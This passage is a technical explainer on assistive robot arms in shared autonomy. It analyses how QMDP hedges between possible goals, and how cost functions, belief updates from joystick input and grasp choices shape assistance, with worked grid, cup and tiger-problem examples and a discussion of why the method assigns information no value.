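So far, the cost-to-go has been proportional to distance, but other cost functions produce different hedges from the same belief. If the cost-to-go is an increasing function f of the distance d to each goal, each goal pulls on the hand with strength b(g) · f′(d), where f′ is the slope of f. With plain distance, the slope is 1, so a goal pulls equally hard from near and far, whereas with squared distance, the slope is 2d, so a goal pulls harder the farther away it is.

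Suppose the hand is at (0, 6), midway between the two objects, and the belief in the left one is 0.75. Under plain distance, the left object pulls with strength 0.75 and the right one with 0.25. These strengths don't change as the hand moves between the objects, so it goes all the way to the left one.

Under squared distance, the pulls at the start are 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3 to the left and 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 to the right. As the hand moves left, the left object's pull weakens and the right object's strengthens. The two are equal at 1.5 when the hand is one unit short of the left object, so it stops there, over empty table. The belief in the left object would have to reach 0.975 for the hand to come within a tenth of a unit of that object.

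The stopping point is the belief-weighted mean of the goal positions, m = Σ_g b(g) · g. A short expansion of the squares shows why:

Σ_g b(g) · ‖x − g‖² = ‖x − m‖² + Σ_g b(g) · ‖g − m‖²

The last term doesn't depend on where the hand is, so minimising the average is the same as moving towards m. The robot can therefore replace any number of goals with a single target, which makes the calculation very easy. That target may even be what the person wants if the goals form one continuous region, such as the free part of a shelf, but if the goals are two cups, there is usually no cup at their mean position.

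Plain distance doesn't always lead the hand to a goal either. It does if the belief in one goal is above one half, because all the others together can't pull the hand away from it. But with three equally likely objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the pulls cancel at the centre and the hand stops there until the belief changes.

The grid shows a related effect on the decision to wait. The table repeats the example with equal beliefs under three ways of penalizing time. In the middle row, the penalty for a step equals the number of steps left to the object, so being far away is penalized especially heavily. In the last row, the penalty for each step is a tenth smaller than for the one before it, as with discounting in much of the POMDP literature.

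| Cost of each step | From (0, 0): forward | From (0, 0): sideways | From (0, 0): wait | From (0, 6): sideways | From (0, 6): wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| number of steps left | 36 | 44.5 | 44 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1, then a tenth less each time | 5.70 | 6.10 | 6.13 | 2.67 | 2.71 |

Moving forward from (0, 0) is the best action under all three cost functions, since it is a good first step toward both objects. At (0, 6), where no move helps with both, the best action depends on the cost function. If the cost function penalizes distance especially heavily, the robot waits until its belief in one object passes 0.6. With discounting, it moves toward one object immediately, even though both are equally likely to be the person's goal. Discounting gives later steps less weight, so the chance of finishing early outweighs the equal chance of finishing late.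 A discount factor that a designer chose for mathematical convenience can therefore make an assistive robot act on a guess about the person's goal.

### A planner that expects to learn nothing

Assistance based on a whole distribution over goals predates the use of QMDP. *Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks* (Hauser, 2012) describes a system in which a person controls a six-dimensional robot arm with a two-dimensional mouse. A predictor estimates the type of task the person intends, such as reaching a fixed target or following a moving one, and continuous details such as the target's position. A motion planner uses these estimates to keep updating the arm's trajectory while avoiding collisions. In simulations, the arm reached fixed targets faster and followed moving ones more closely than with comparable techniques.

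As Javdani and colleagues describe it, Hauser's planner picks the trajectory with the lowest expected cost under the current distribution, assuming that no more information will arrive. The arm follows the trajectory for a while, the predictor updates the distribution, and the planner replans. To keep this fast, the planner uses squared distance as its cost. By the identity above, a planner that minimises this cost alone aims for the weighted mean of the targets. QMDP can avoid this behaviour because it works with any cost function for which the robot can compute known-goal values.

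The two methods also make opposite assumptions about the future. QMDP plans as if the robot will know everything after its next action, while Hauser's planner works as if the robot will never learn anything more. Hauser's assumption gives a pessimistic estimate when both calculations use the same costs. The robot could still follow a trajectory that ignores future pushes, so the expected cost of that trajectory can't be below the true optimum.

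On the grid with a cost of 1 per step, the best plan without further information is to visit one object and then the other. This plan reaches the person's object after either 8 or 12 steps, for an average of 10. Since QMDP's estimate is 8, the true optimum is between 8 and 10.

Under this plan, the hand can take its two sideways steps at any point on the way to the first object without changing the average, so starting forward has no advantage. Going forward first helps only a robot that expects to find out which object the person wants, because it leaves the choice of side until later. QMDP's assumption about the future is much too optimistic, but on the grid it also makes the robot hedge. Hauser's planner hedges instead because its cost function uses squared distance, which gives a position between the targets a lower cost than one far from either.

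### Comparison with a robot that waits until it is confident

A predict-then-act robot given the same grid task starts helping when its belief in one object reaches 0.8. For simplicity, the person's pushes are only signals and the robot does all the moving. At each step the person pushes left or right, towards the intended object 60% of the time, so a push to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left object by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. In this example, the person wants the left object and every push happens to be to the left.

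| Step | Belief in the left object | Robot with a threshold of 0.8 | QMDP robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | waits | forward |
| 2 | 0.69 | waits | forward |
| 3 | 0.77 | waits | forward |
| 4 | 0.84 | starts towards the left object | forward |

The QMDP robot takes two more steps forward and then two to the left, so it arrives after 8 steps. The threshold robot arrives after 11. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would remove the delay, but the robot would then commit to a goal after one push and be wrong 40% of the time. If its route began with a sideways step, each wrong commitment would add two steps. The QMDP robot doesn't move sideways until step 7, so its estimate of the goal can change before then without lengthening its path.

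If the pushes alternate between left and right, the belief moves between 0.6 and 0.5, and the threshold robot never starts. The QMDP robot still completes the six forward steps. After that, like the threshold robot, it can't tell which side to choose.

In real teleoperation, the arm usually follows the joystick while the goal is uncertain, so those three steps aren't entirely wasted. A person who steers well may lose little time, but they have to provide all of the forward motion, including the part a robot could have provided before the goal was clear.

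Many systems increase their help gradually instead of switching it on at a threshold. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) compared an aggressive mode, which takes charge once confidence passes a threshold, with a timid mode, in which assistance grows with confidence but levels off before the robot is fully in charge. The eight participants always had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the task types, the robot predicted whichever object was closer, so it kept choosing the wrong one until the person's input moved nearer to the right one. Both modes help with a single predicted object, and neither favors a direction because it would help with both objects.

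How much such a system helps depends on how it measures confidence. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) suggests max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. It also mentions using the probability of the predicted goal. If D is 4 in the grid example, confidence under the distance formula is zero at (0, 0), so the robot gives no help there, although moving forward would help with both objects. At (0, 6), confidence is 0.5 for whichever object the robot has predicted, so it starts to help even if both objects are equally likely and its prediction could easily be wrong.

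Javdani and colleagues used this distance measure for the blending method in their 2015 experiment, in which people steered a robot arm to a canteen, a block or a cup. The participants didn't know which method they would get first, but the difference was obvious as soon as a trial began, because only the hedging method assisted from the starting position.

### When the goals share a good first action

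Hedging helps when the same first actions are good for all the goals. This is typical when objects are close together but far from the hand, since they all lie in roughly the same direction. The goal is also hardest to predict in this situation, so a predict-then-act robot has to wait longest, while a hedging robot can already move the hand closer to the whole group.

The assistance depends on the direction in which the route to each goal begins, which can differ from the direction of the goal itself. If two objects are far apart behind a wall with a single gap, both routes begin by going to the gap, and the robot can give full assistance until it gets there. If a long partition separates two neighbouring cups, the routes may split at once. The formula for w still works if n_g points along the start of the best route to g instead of straight at g.

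Goals may also share only one component of an action. Javdani and colleagues describe a trial in which the hand first moved, without any input, to the position with the lowest average cost. It then followed the person's pushes forward and to the left, and rotated to grasp one object as that object came to dominate the robot's belief. The robot could adjust the hand's position for several objects at once, but the final grasp was specific to one.

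The assistance always moved the hand towards all the objects along one axis, and one participant took advantage of this. In three trials with the hedging method, this person never pushed the joystick in that direction. They let the robot do most of the moving and used the other directions to correct it.

When the goals are on opposite sides of the hand, no motion makes progress toward both. The QMDP robot and the threshold robot must both wait for evidence or guess, and the QMDP robot's only advantage is that it takes into account how bad a wrong guess would be. Hedging also helps little when the first push identifies the goal, because a predict-then-act robot can then start almost as early.

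## Turning the formula into a controller for a robot arm

Javdani and colleagues built a controller on the QMDP rule in 2015 and revised it in 2018. In both versions, the robot knows where a few objects are and helps a person steer its hand to one of them. One control cycle goes as follows:

1. Read the joystick and convert the push into u, the hand velocity it would produce without assistance.
2. Update the belief about which object the person wants.
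3. For each object, work out how the cost-to-go would change if the hand moved slightly in any direction.
4. Average these changes by belief and choose the assistance a, a second velocity in the direction that lowers the average fastest.
5. Move the hand with both velocities, observe its new pose, and start again.

The controller repeats this 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each cycle.

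In the earlier tables, we scored a few actions and picked the one with the lowest score. A real robot hand can move at any velocity, and there is usually no direct way to find the best one. Step 4 therefore uses the slope of the QMDP score at the current pose. If the cost-to-go is distance, this slope gives the belief-weighted direction w from the grid example.

The two versions combine the person's command and the assistance differently on paper. In 2018, the person's velocity and the robot's velocity both move the hand. In 2015, only the robot's command a moved it, but the cost included a penalty (a − u)² for departing from the joystick. Let G be the slope of the average cost-to-go. For a small movement, the 2015 robot minimizes G · a + (a − u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

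a = u − G/2

The hand executes the person's command plus a correction that depends only on the hand's pose and the belief. Javdani and colleagues note that the two versions are identical after this kind of linearization.

A push therefore changes the hand's velocity by as much as it would without assistance. But the person may have to work against the correction. If the correction is 3 cm/s to the left and the person pushes right at 5 cm/s, the hand moves right at only 2 cm/s until the belief changes.

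### What counts as evidence about the goal

The belief update needs the probability of each push under each goal. The maximum-entropy model starts from whole sequences of poses and pushes, and the probability of a sequence falls exponentially with its cost to the person. For a single push, this leads to

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

Here V_g and Q_g are the person's costs when steering without help. Strictly, they are "soft" values, which replace the minimum in value iteration with a smooth version that takes every possible push into account. Soft values are too slow to compute for an arm that moves continuously, so the controller uses ordinary values, following an approximation by Dragan and Srinivasa.

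With ordinary values, Q_g − V_g is the extra cost of a push, compared with the best action, if the goal is g. Suppose a push to the left has no extra cost if the person wants the left cup and an extra cost of 1.5 units if they want the right one. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) The likelihoods are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1.5) = 0.22, so a belief of 0.5 in the left cup rises to 0.82.

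Larger costs make the robot confident much sooner. If every cost were twice as large, the same push would raise the belief to 0.95, although QMDP would still rank the actions the same way for a given belief. A designer who sets the cost function by hand is therefore also setting how carefully the robot assumes the person steers.

Many goal predictors compare the hand's starting pose with its present pose, rather than looking at individual pushes, and calculate how efficient the movement has been for each goal. This works when the person makes all the movements, but it creates a feedback loop when the robot makes some of them. Suppose two cups are 10 cm away on opposite sides of the hand, each centimetre has a cost of 1, and the belief in the left cup is 0.55. The robot moves the hand 1 cm to the left while the person does nothing. This movement wastes nothing if the goal is the left cup,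 but 2 units if it is the right cup, since the hand has to come back. The predictor would raise the belief in the left cup to 0.90, and after another centimetre to 0.99.

Javdani and colleagues instead multiply the likelihoods of the individual pushes, judging each from the pose where the person made it, regardless of how the hand got there. In the example, the person hasn't pushed, and doing nothing is equally wasteful for both cups, so the belief stays at 0.55.

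### Several ways to grasp the same object

A person who wants a cup usually doesn't mind how the robot grasps it. Javdani and colleagues call each acceptable grasp pose a target, and their illustration of a ball has 16. They show that the robot can solve for each target separately and then combine the results. If V_κ(x) is the lowest cost-to-go for target κ, then

V_g(x) = min_κ V_κ(x)

and Q_g for an action equals Q_κ for the target with the lowest cost-to-go after that action. The result has two conditions: the arm must move deterministically, and the model of the person must be deterministic too. It also assumes that each step has the cost belonging to the target that is best after that step.

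The cost-to-go for the object can't be higher than for its lowest-cost grasp, because the robot can choose that grasp and stick to it. Javdani and colleagues prove that it can't be lower either by working backwards from the last time step. Intuitively, nothing unexpected can happen on the way that would make it worth switching to another grasp.

This equality can fail when movements have random outcomes. Suppose the hand's next movement takes one second and ends to the left or right of a cup with equal probability. From either side, the near grasp takes 2 more seconds and the far grasp takes 6. A robot that must choose a grasp before the movement needs 1 + (2 + 6)/2 = 5 seconds on average, whichever grasp it chooses, while one that can choose afterwards needs only 1 + 2 = 3. Taking the minimum over the grasps would give 5, which is too high. Modeling the person's pushes as random causes the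 same problem.

The next example shows why grasps need different treatment from goals. A cup has one grasp on its left side and one on its right. The table gives the cost, in seconds, of starting in each direction.

| Next action | Q for the left grasp | Q for the right grasp | Minimum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| towards the left grasp | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| straight ahead | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
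| towards the right grasp | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If the robot takes the minimum, it heads for one of the two grasps, and either is fine. If it treated the grasps as two goals with a belief of 0.5 each, it would average them and move straight ahead, towards the body of the cup. The robot should take the minimum over grasps because it can choose the grasp, but it has to average over objects because the person chooses the object.

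Predicting the person's goal calls for a different combination, because the person may be heading for any of the grasps. Javdani and colleagues use a soft minimum, −log Σ_κ exp(−V_κ), which includes every grasp but gives the cheap ones the most weight. The likelihood of a push becomes

P(u | x, g) = Σ_κ exp(−Q_κ(x, u)) / Σ_κ exp(−V_κ(x))

This result requires deterministic motion, but it still holds when the person's pushes are random. Both results keep the computation small. With three objects and 16 grasps per object, the robot needs the values for 48 targets in each cycle, and it can compute each one from a formula.

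### The cost function and the behaviour it causes

The formula comes from a simple cost function. If d is the distance from the hand to a target, the cost of a step is α when d is greater than a threshold δ, and α · d/δ otherwise. Javdani and colleagues chose this shape because they observed that people move quickly and steadily when the hand is far from an object, then slow down near the object to line up the hand. The robot uses the same cost function for its own actions, so it should move similarly.

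If the hand travels straight to the target at a constant speed of one unit of distance per unit of time, adding up the cost along the way gives

V_κ = α · (d − δ/2) when d is greater than δ

V_κ = α · d² / (2δ) when d is at most δ

The slope of V_κ determines how strongly the target pulls on the hand. With α = 1 and δ = 10 cm, the numbers are as follows:

| Distance to the target | Cost-to-go | Strength of the pull |
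| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm | 25 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 5 | 1 |
| 5 cm | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 cm | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Far from all the objects, the cost-to-go grows linearly with distance, so each object pulls the arm in proportion to its probability. Within 10 cm of an object, the cost-to-go grows with the square of the distance, so that object's pull weakens as the arm approaches, which lets the person adjust the final pose. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an arm with a similar speed profile, which moves at 0.1 m/s, slows when it is very close to the goal pose, and stops there. That system plans for a single known goal, although the paper notes that the problem could have several.

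The fading pull can also stop the hand too early. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.75 to a nearby cup and 0.25 to another cup more than 10 cm away on the opposite side. When the hand is d cm from the near cup, that cup pulls with strength 0.75 · d/10 and the far one with 0.25. These pulls balance at d = 3.3 cm, so the hand would stop there if the probabilities stayed the same.

The belief changes even when the user doesn't push, because the cost function also affects the prediction. Doing nothing has a lower cost close to a target than far from one, so a pause near a cup counts as evidence for that cup. Suppose the hand's normal speed is 10 cm/s, or 0.2 cm per cycle, so a step far from a target costs 0.2. At 3.3 cm from the near cup, a one-cycle pause costs 0.067 if that cup is the goal and 0.2 if the other one is. After ten cycles (a fifth of a second) without a push, the odds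 have grown by a factor of about 3.8 and the belief in the near cup has risen to 0.92. The hand then moves to within a centimetre of that cup.

This inference is reasonable if the person brought the hand to the cup and is now lining it up. But the robot may have brought the hand there while the person did nothing. Although updating the belief from only the person's inputs removes the direct feedback from the robot's motion, some feedback remains with this cost function because the robot influences where the person pauses.

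If the robot's vision gets the target's position slightly wrong, the robot resists a person who corrects it, because the pull disappears only at the estimated position. Javdani and colleagues saw this when people used the arm to pick up food, and suggest detecting such cases and reducing the assistance. The cost function also doesn't penalise collisions, and it measures the time to reach a goal, not the person's effort.

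### What the person will do next

Q_g includes the cost of everything that happens after the next action, so the robot needs an assumption about the person's future pushes. Javdani and colleagues consider three: random pushes drawn from the model of the person, the most likely push at every step, and no further pushes. Javdani's doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017), adds a fourth, in which the person finishes the task without help.

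| Assumption | What the robot has to compute | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random pushes | many simulated trials for each goal, with the robot's own response at every step | very slow |
| most likely pushes | one simulated trial for each goal | depends on a single prediction of the person's behaviour |
| no further pushes | a formula, for many cost functions | leaves out the person's future actions |
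| no further help | the person's own cost-to-go | leaves out the robot's future help |

The experiments with real arms assume that the person makes no further pushes. Of the four assumptions, only this one requires no model of the person to compute Q_g, so errors in such a model can distort the belief but not the cost estimates. The assumption also satisfies the deterministic condition in the theorem about grasp poses, because a person who never pushes is perfectly predictable.

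The robot can't plan around the person if it assumes that they will do nothing. Suppose it has to rotate the wrist and move the hand sideways, which take it two seconds each. It estimates four seconds for either order, so it has no preference. But the person can easily move the hand sideways with the joystick and has to switch modes to rotate the wrist. The robot should therefore rotate the wrist first and let the person start on the sideways movement, but its estimate doesn't account for the person's help.

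The robot also can't predict that the person will resist its help. If one route is slightly shorter but the person always steers towards another, the robot keeps choosing the shorter one and the person keeps pushing against it. The robot uses these pushes to update its belief about the goal, but it doesn't learn which route the person prefers. In the grasping study, some participants opposed the assistance even in directions where knowing the goal wouldn't have changed it.

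### Working next to a person

Javdani and colleagues also apply the controller to teaming, in which the person and the robot move separately. In their gift-wrapping task, four boxes stand in a row on a table. The person ties a ribbon around each box, and a two-armed robot called HERB stamps each one. They shouldn't work on the same box at once, so the robot has to predict which box the person will work on next and choose a different one.

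A restriction set R lists the pairs of goals that the two can't pursue together. If the person is working on box g, the robot's cost-to-go is the lowest among the boxes it may still choose:

V_g^robot(x) = min V_h(x), over all boxes h for which (g, h) is not in R

The robot can choose any permitted box, so it takes the minimum over its own boxes and the average over the person's. This minimum is the same as the one for grasp poses, and the same proof applies. When a box is finished, the system removes it from the relevant list of goals, and the process continues until the robot has stamped every box.

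For example, suppose box A is 2 seconds to the left of the robot's hand, box B is 2 seconds to the right, and box C is 2.5 seconds straight ahead. The person is equally likely to be reaching for A or B. The table shows the total time the robot would take to reach a permitted box, depending on which direction it moves for the next second.

| Robot's next action | Person wants A | Person wants B | Average by belief |
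| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| towards A | 3.69 | 2 | 2.85 |
| towards B | 2 | 3.69 | 2.85 |
| towards C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The robot starts towards C, although it would never choose C if it knew which box the person wanted. Once its belief that the person wants A passes about 0.7, it turns towards B. A predict-then-act robot that picks the nearest permitted box would go for either A or B and sometimes get in the person's way.

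The restriction set is a crude way to avoid collisions. It rules out a whole box even if there is room for both hands, and it doesn't stop the robot from passing close to the person on the way to another box. Javdani and colleagues suggest penalizing collisions and movements that people would find socially unacceptable. They left these penalties out so that the robot could still compute its values from a formula.

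### When people respond to the help

All of these versions assume that the person steers as if the robot weren't helping. Javdani thinks shared autonomy would ideally be a cooperative game in which the person and the robot learn and adapt to each other. He rejects this for real-time control because models of how people learn are limited and the computation is intractable for a continuous arm.

The assumption affects both the belief and the choice of assistance. People who trust the robot may stop pushing while it moves in the right direction, and the model treats this pause as wasted time. The robot may also miss a good route that is hard to steer by joystick but easy for a robot, because the model doesn't account for the person relying on the robot's help.

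Javdani's thesis relaxes the assumption by learning how each person responds to assistance. It starts with a model of how that person steers without help, then finds the closest model, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that matches the person's average behaviour in trials with help. It describes that behaviour with a few features, such as whether the person opposed the robot in the last few steps and how much a move depends on the robot's help to be useful.

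The robot then simulates a short sequence of its own actions and the person's likely responses, and adds an estimate of the remaining cost. It does this for each goal and uses QMDP to combine the results, as before. Actions that the person is likely to resist get a higher cost, and actions that let them reach the goal without further input get a lower one.

A better model changes how the robot helps, which changes how the person behaves, so the earlier data no longer match that behavior. Javdani therefore trains a new model after every trial on the data from all the trials so far, a method known as DAgger.

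Javdani tested the system on an on-screen grid with 55 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They steered a simulated robot with one mode for horizontal movement and another for vertical. Switching modes added a delay of 800 milliseconds, compared with 80 for crossing an ordinary square. The assistance could only switch modes, so the robot couldn't finish a task alone, and he estimated the remaining cost as if the person would finish without help.

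| Method | Average cost | Share of steps with conflicting mode switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no assistance | 35.7 | not applicable |
| assistance that assumes people ignore it | 18.8 | 5.7% |
| assistance that learns how people respond | 18.1 | 3.3% |

A conflict is a step at which the person and the robot both switched modes and cancelled each other out. Both differences between the assisted methods were statistically significant (p = 0.039 for cost and p = 0.015 for conflicts). Learning reduced conflicts by about two fifths but reduced the cost by only 4%, while assistance designed as if people ignored it had already reduced the cost by 47%. The simple assumption therefore seems to have been enough to get most of the benefit in this task. The assumption might matter more on an arm that moves by itself, where people have more to resist, but Javdani's method needs to simulate sequences,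 which is too slow for continuous control.

### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses Bayes' rule in much the same way to update a belief from the person's inputs, but it blends the person's command with the robot's action according to its confidence. It trains a policy for each goal on demonstrations from several operators. Each policy outputs one action but no costs for the alternatives. QMDP needs those costs because the best compromise between goals may be an action that none of the policies outputs.

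One of the comparison methods in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* adapts to several goals at once and weights them by distance, which is simpler than maintaining a belief about the person's goal. But if closer objects get more weight, the hand will tend to drift towards an object that the person is only steering past.

Fu and colleagues stress that the robot can infer the right goal only if that goal is on its list of candidates. In Javdani and colleagues' controller, the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, so if the person wants a spoon and the list contains only cups, all the assistance pulls towards the cups. A robot that helps immediately makes this mistake from the start, while one that waits until it is confident about the goal might not interfere.

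*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) credits hindsight optimization with making assistance possible when confidence about the goal is low. It objects that such planners make simplifying assumptions about goals and rely on discrete optimization instead of learning from interaction. The objection about goals applies to the arm controller, which needs a list of candidate goals and assumes that the person's goal never changes. The objection about discrete optimization is less accurate, since the controller handles continuous poses and velocities. But the controller doesn't learn from interaction, and Javdani's extension does so only on a grid.

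## Why information is worth nothing in the approximation

The arm controller learns about the goal only from pushes that the person makes anyway. A robot could also gather information actively, by asking which cup the person wants or by moving the hand to a place where people who want different cups push in different directions. These actions take time or effort now, and their only benefit is that the resulting observations improve the robot's later choices. In the QMDP score, this benefit has a value of exactly zero.

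### How the observations drop out of the score

To prove this, split the next situation x′ into a physical part y′ (the pose of the arm and the positions of the objects) and an observation o (the person's next push, or the answer to a question). The probability of the pair is

P(x′ | x, a, g) = P(y′ | x, a, g) · P(o | y′, a, g)

Suppose the observation carries information but has no physical effect. A robot that already knows the goal has no use for it, so the known-goal value depends only on y′:

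Q_g(x, a) = C_g(x, a) + Σ_y′ P(y′ | x, a, g) · V_g(y′) · Σ_o P(o | y′, a, g)

The last sum is 1 whatever the individual probabilities are, because some observation always occurs. It therefore drops out:

Q_g(x, a) = C_g(x, a) + Σ_y′ P(y′ | x, a, g) · V_g(y′)

QMDP averages an action's cost-to-go under each goal, weighted by b(g), the belief the robot holds before it acts. This average doesn't include the probabilities of future observations, so two actions with the same costs and physical effects under every goal get the same score, even if one reveals the goal and the other reveals nothing.

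The sum over observations stays in the exact equation because the future cost V(y′, b_o) depends on the belief b_o that follows each observation o.

A push on a joystick usually moves the robot's hand as well as revealing something about the user's goal. If the robot's model includes the movement, the movement affects the score, but the information about the goal still doesn't.

The same is true of POMDPs in general. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the QMDP equations using only rewards and transition probabilities. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, only the observation function describes what an action reveals, so a rule that omits this function can't distinguish asking a question from pausing.

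### Asking, waiting and fetching

In this invented example, a robot has to bring a person one of two cups, and it believes each is equally likely to be the right one. Fetching a cup costs 4 if it is the right one and 14 if it is the wrong one, which includes going back for the other. Asking the person costs 2.5 and reveals which cup is right. Waiting costs 1 and reveals nothing.

| Next action | Cost of this step | Cost afterwards if the robot knows the goal | QMDP score | Exact cost |
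| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch a cup | 4 or 14 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ask | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| wait | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best action is to ask, at a total cost of 6.5. A robot using QMDP waits instead, because QMDP assumes the robot will know the right cup one step later and can then fetch it for 4, which gives an estimated total of 5. Waiting changes neither the robot's situation nor its belief, so the three scores stay the same and it waits again. It never fetches a cup, and its actual cost grows without limit while the estimate stays at 5.

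*Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) describes a similar problem for a controller that acts on the most likely state. If the controller takes no actions that gain information, its belief may never change and it can get stuck. The paper adds that QMDP doesn't favour such actions either.

Without the answer to the question, the robot's best option in this example is to fetch a cup at random, at an expected cost of 9. Knowing the answer reduces this to 4 because the robot can fetch the right cup. The saving of 5 is twice the 2.5 that asking costs. QMDP assigns the answer no value because it puts the later cost at 4 whether or not the robot has asked.

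Weaker evidence also has value. In the table of pushes from the start, a belief of 0.75 in the left cup turned into 0.9, 0.75 or 0.375 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the robot can only choose which cup to fetch, its expected cost before the push is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 14 = 6.5. After the push it is 5, 6.5 or 7.75, which averages 6.0, so seeing the push is worth 0.5. The saving comes from the third case, in which the robot fetches the right cup instead of the left.

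*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves that the expected value of an observation is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the observation and act as it would have without it. For QMDP the value is always zero, because the future cost in its score, Σ_g b(g) · V_g, is a linear function of the belief. The beliefs after an observation average to the belief before it, so the future cost stays the same on average too.

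QMDP can also wait when the robot's belief is already strong enough to act on. If p is the probability the robot assigns to the more likely cup, fetching that cup has an expected cost of 14 − 10p. This is less than the 6.5 for asking once p is above 0.75, so an optimal robot fetches from there on. QMDP compares fetching with its score of 5 for waiting, so it keeps waiting until p is above 0.9, even though no question is needed above 0.75.

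A planner that discards all observations, which Hauskrecht treats as the opposite extreme to assuming full observability, also gives information no value. In the cup example, such a planner would calculate an expected cost of 9 for fetching, whether now or later, so it would fetch a cup at once instead of waiting or asking. That cost is 2.5 above the optimum, but the person gets the cup.

### Informative actions for other reasons

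Many descriptions of QMDP claim more than the proof supports. Sutton and Barto, in the lecture slides *Partial Observability*, write that it "cannot produce policies that act to gain information". QMDP never chooses an action in order to gain information, but the quote is easy to misread as a claim that a robot using QMDP will never ask, look or listen. If the robot in the cup example could not wait, QMDP would choose asking at 6.5 over fetching at 9. It would do so even if the person couldn't hear the question, because asking would only be a way to pass the time until the goal becomes known.

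The standard illustration is the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen. In the version by Kaelbling and colleagues, with rewards converted to costs, opening the tiger's door costs 100, opening the other costs −10 (a gain of 10), and listening costs 1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

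QMDP assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is after any action. The two positions of the tiger are mirror images, so they have the same known-state cost-to-go, and opening a door or listening both lead to that same future cost. It cancels out of the comparison. If p is the probability that a door is safe, QMDP compares a cost of 1 for listening with

100 · (1 − p) − 10 · p = 100 − 110p

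for opening it. Opening is cheaper once p is above 99/110 = 0.9.

An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 therefore listens. Hearing the tiger once on the left raises the belief that it is there to 0.85, which isn't enough to open a door. If the agent hears it on the left again, the belief rises to 0.97 and it opens the right door. If the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5 and the agent keeps listening. The optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed, with later rewards discounted, is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other, and QMDP does the same when it starts from 0.5.

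The match depends on the problem's parameters. Kaelbling and colleagues also report that if listening is only 65% accurate, an optimal agent waits for a difference of five before opening a door. QMDP keeps its threshold of 0.9 because its score doesn't depend on accuracy. A difference of four gives a belief of 0.92, so QMDP opens a door at four instead of waiting for five.

If we add an action that does nothing and costs 0.5, QMDP prefers it to listening because both lead to the same future cost. The agent therefore waits forever, losing 0.5 per step. An agent that followed the listening policy would gain about 1.1 per step on average. In each round, it listens 2.7 times on average at a cost of 1 each, then gains an average of 6.7 by opening a door. The sounds are as informative as before, and QMDP stops using them only because waiting costs less.

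QMDP listens in the version of the tiger problem that Arora and colleagues use to argue that agents of this kind never do. In that version, hearing is perfect, and the reward is 100 for opening the safe door, 0 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. By their own formula, listening scores 99 and opening a door scores 50. They reason that an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so a method built from known-state solutions won't either. That inference would work for a rule that picks the best action for one likely or sampled state. But QMDP can pick an action that isn't best in any state, as when the hand moved straight ahead between two cups.

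The other example is a better case against QMDP. A drone has to find a car in one of nine cells. It can move to a neighbouring cell at a cost of 1, or climb at a cost of 2 and see where the car is. QMDP does skip the climb, because it assumes the drone will learn the car's position anyway, and moving has a lower cost and may bring the drone closer.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls policies derived from QMDP "inherently sub-optimal", since an optimal policy must balance learning about the state against acting on current knowledge. That is a good reason to expect losses, but the tiger problem shows they don't always occur.

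In shared autonomy, movement can also reveal information as a side effect. The forward steps on the grid moved the hand to where pushes towards the two objects differ most, but QMDP would have taken the same steps if the person had never pushed.

### The defence from free information

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of explicit information gathering is the main drawback of their method. They give several reasons why it should do little harm in shared autonomy. People give input all the time, so the robot learns about the goal without trying to. The input becomes informative when the goals call for different actions, which is when the robot needs it. And a robot that deliberately gathered information might move the hand against the person's wishes or treat the person as an oracle to be questioned, which earlier research suggests is frustrating. (They also cite experiments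 on robot hands by Koval and colleagues, in which QMDP performed about as well as methods that gather information.)

The argument holds only if the input is both frequent and informative. Suppose the person in the cup example pushes the joystick once during each wait, and the push points towards the correct cup with a fixed probability. The QMDP scores don't change, so the robot waits until its belief in one cup is above 0.9 and then fetches that cup.

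| Pushes that point to the right cup | Average number of waits | Average total cost with QMDP | Optimal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no pushes | endless | unlimited | 6.5 |
| 60% | 25.2 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| 85% | 2.7 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

QMDP is optimal or close to it when pushes are clear, but when they are weak, it incurs more than four times the penalty of asking. The robot eventually fetches a cup, but QMDP doesn't account for the benefit of asking one question instead of waiting 25 times.

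### When people stop pushing

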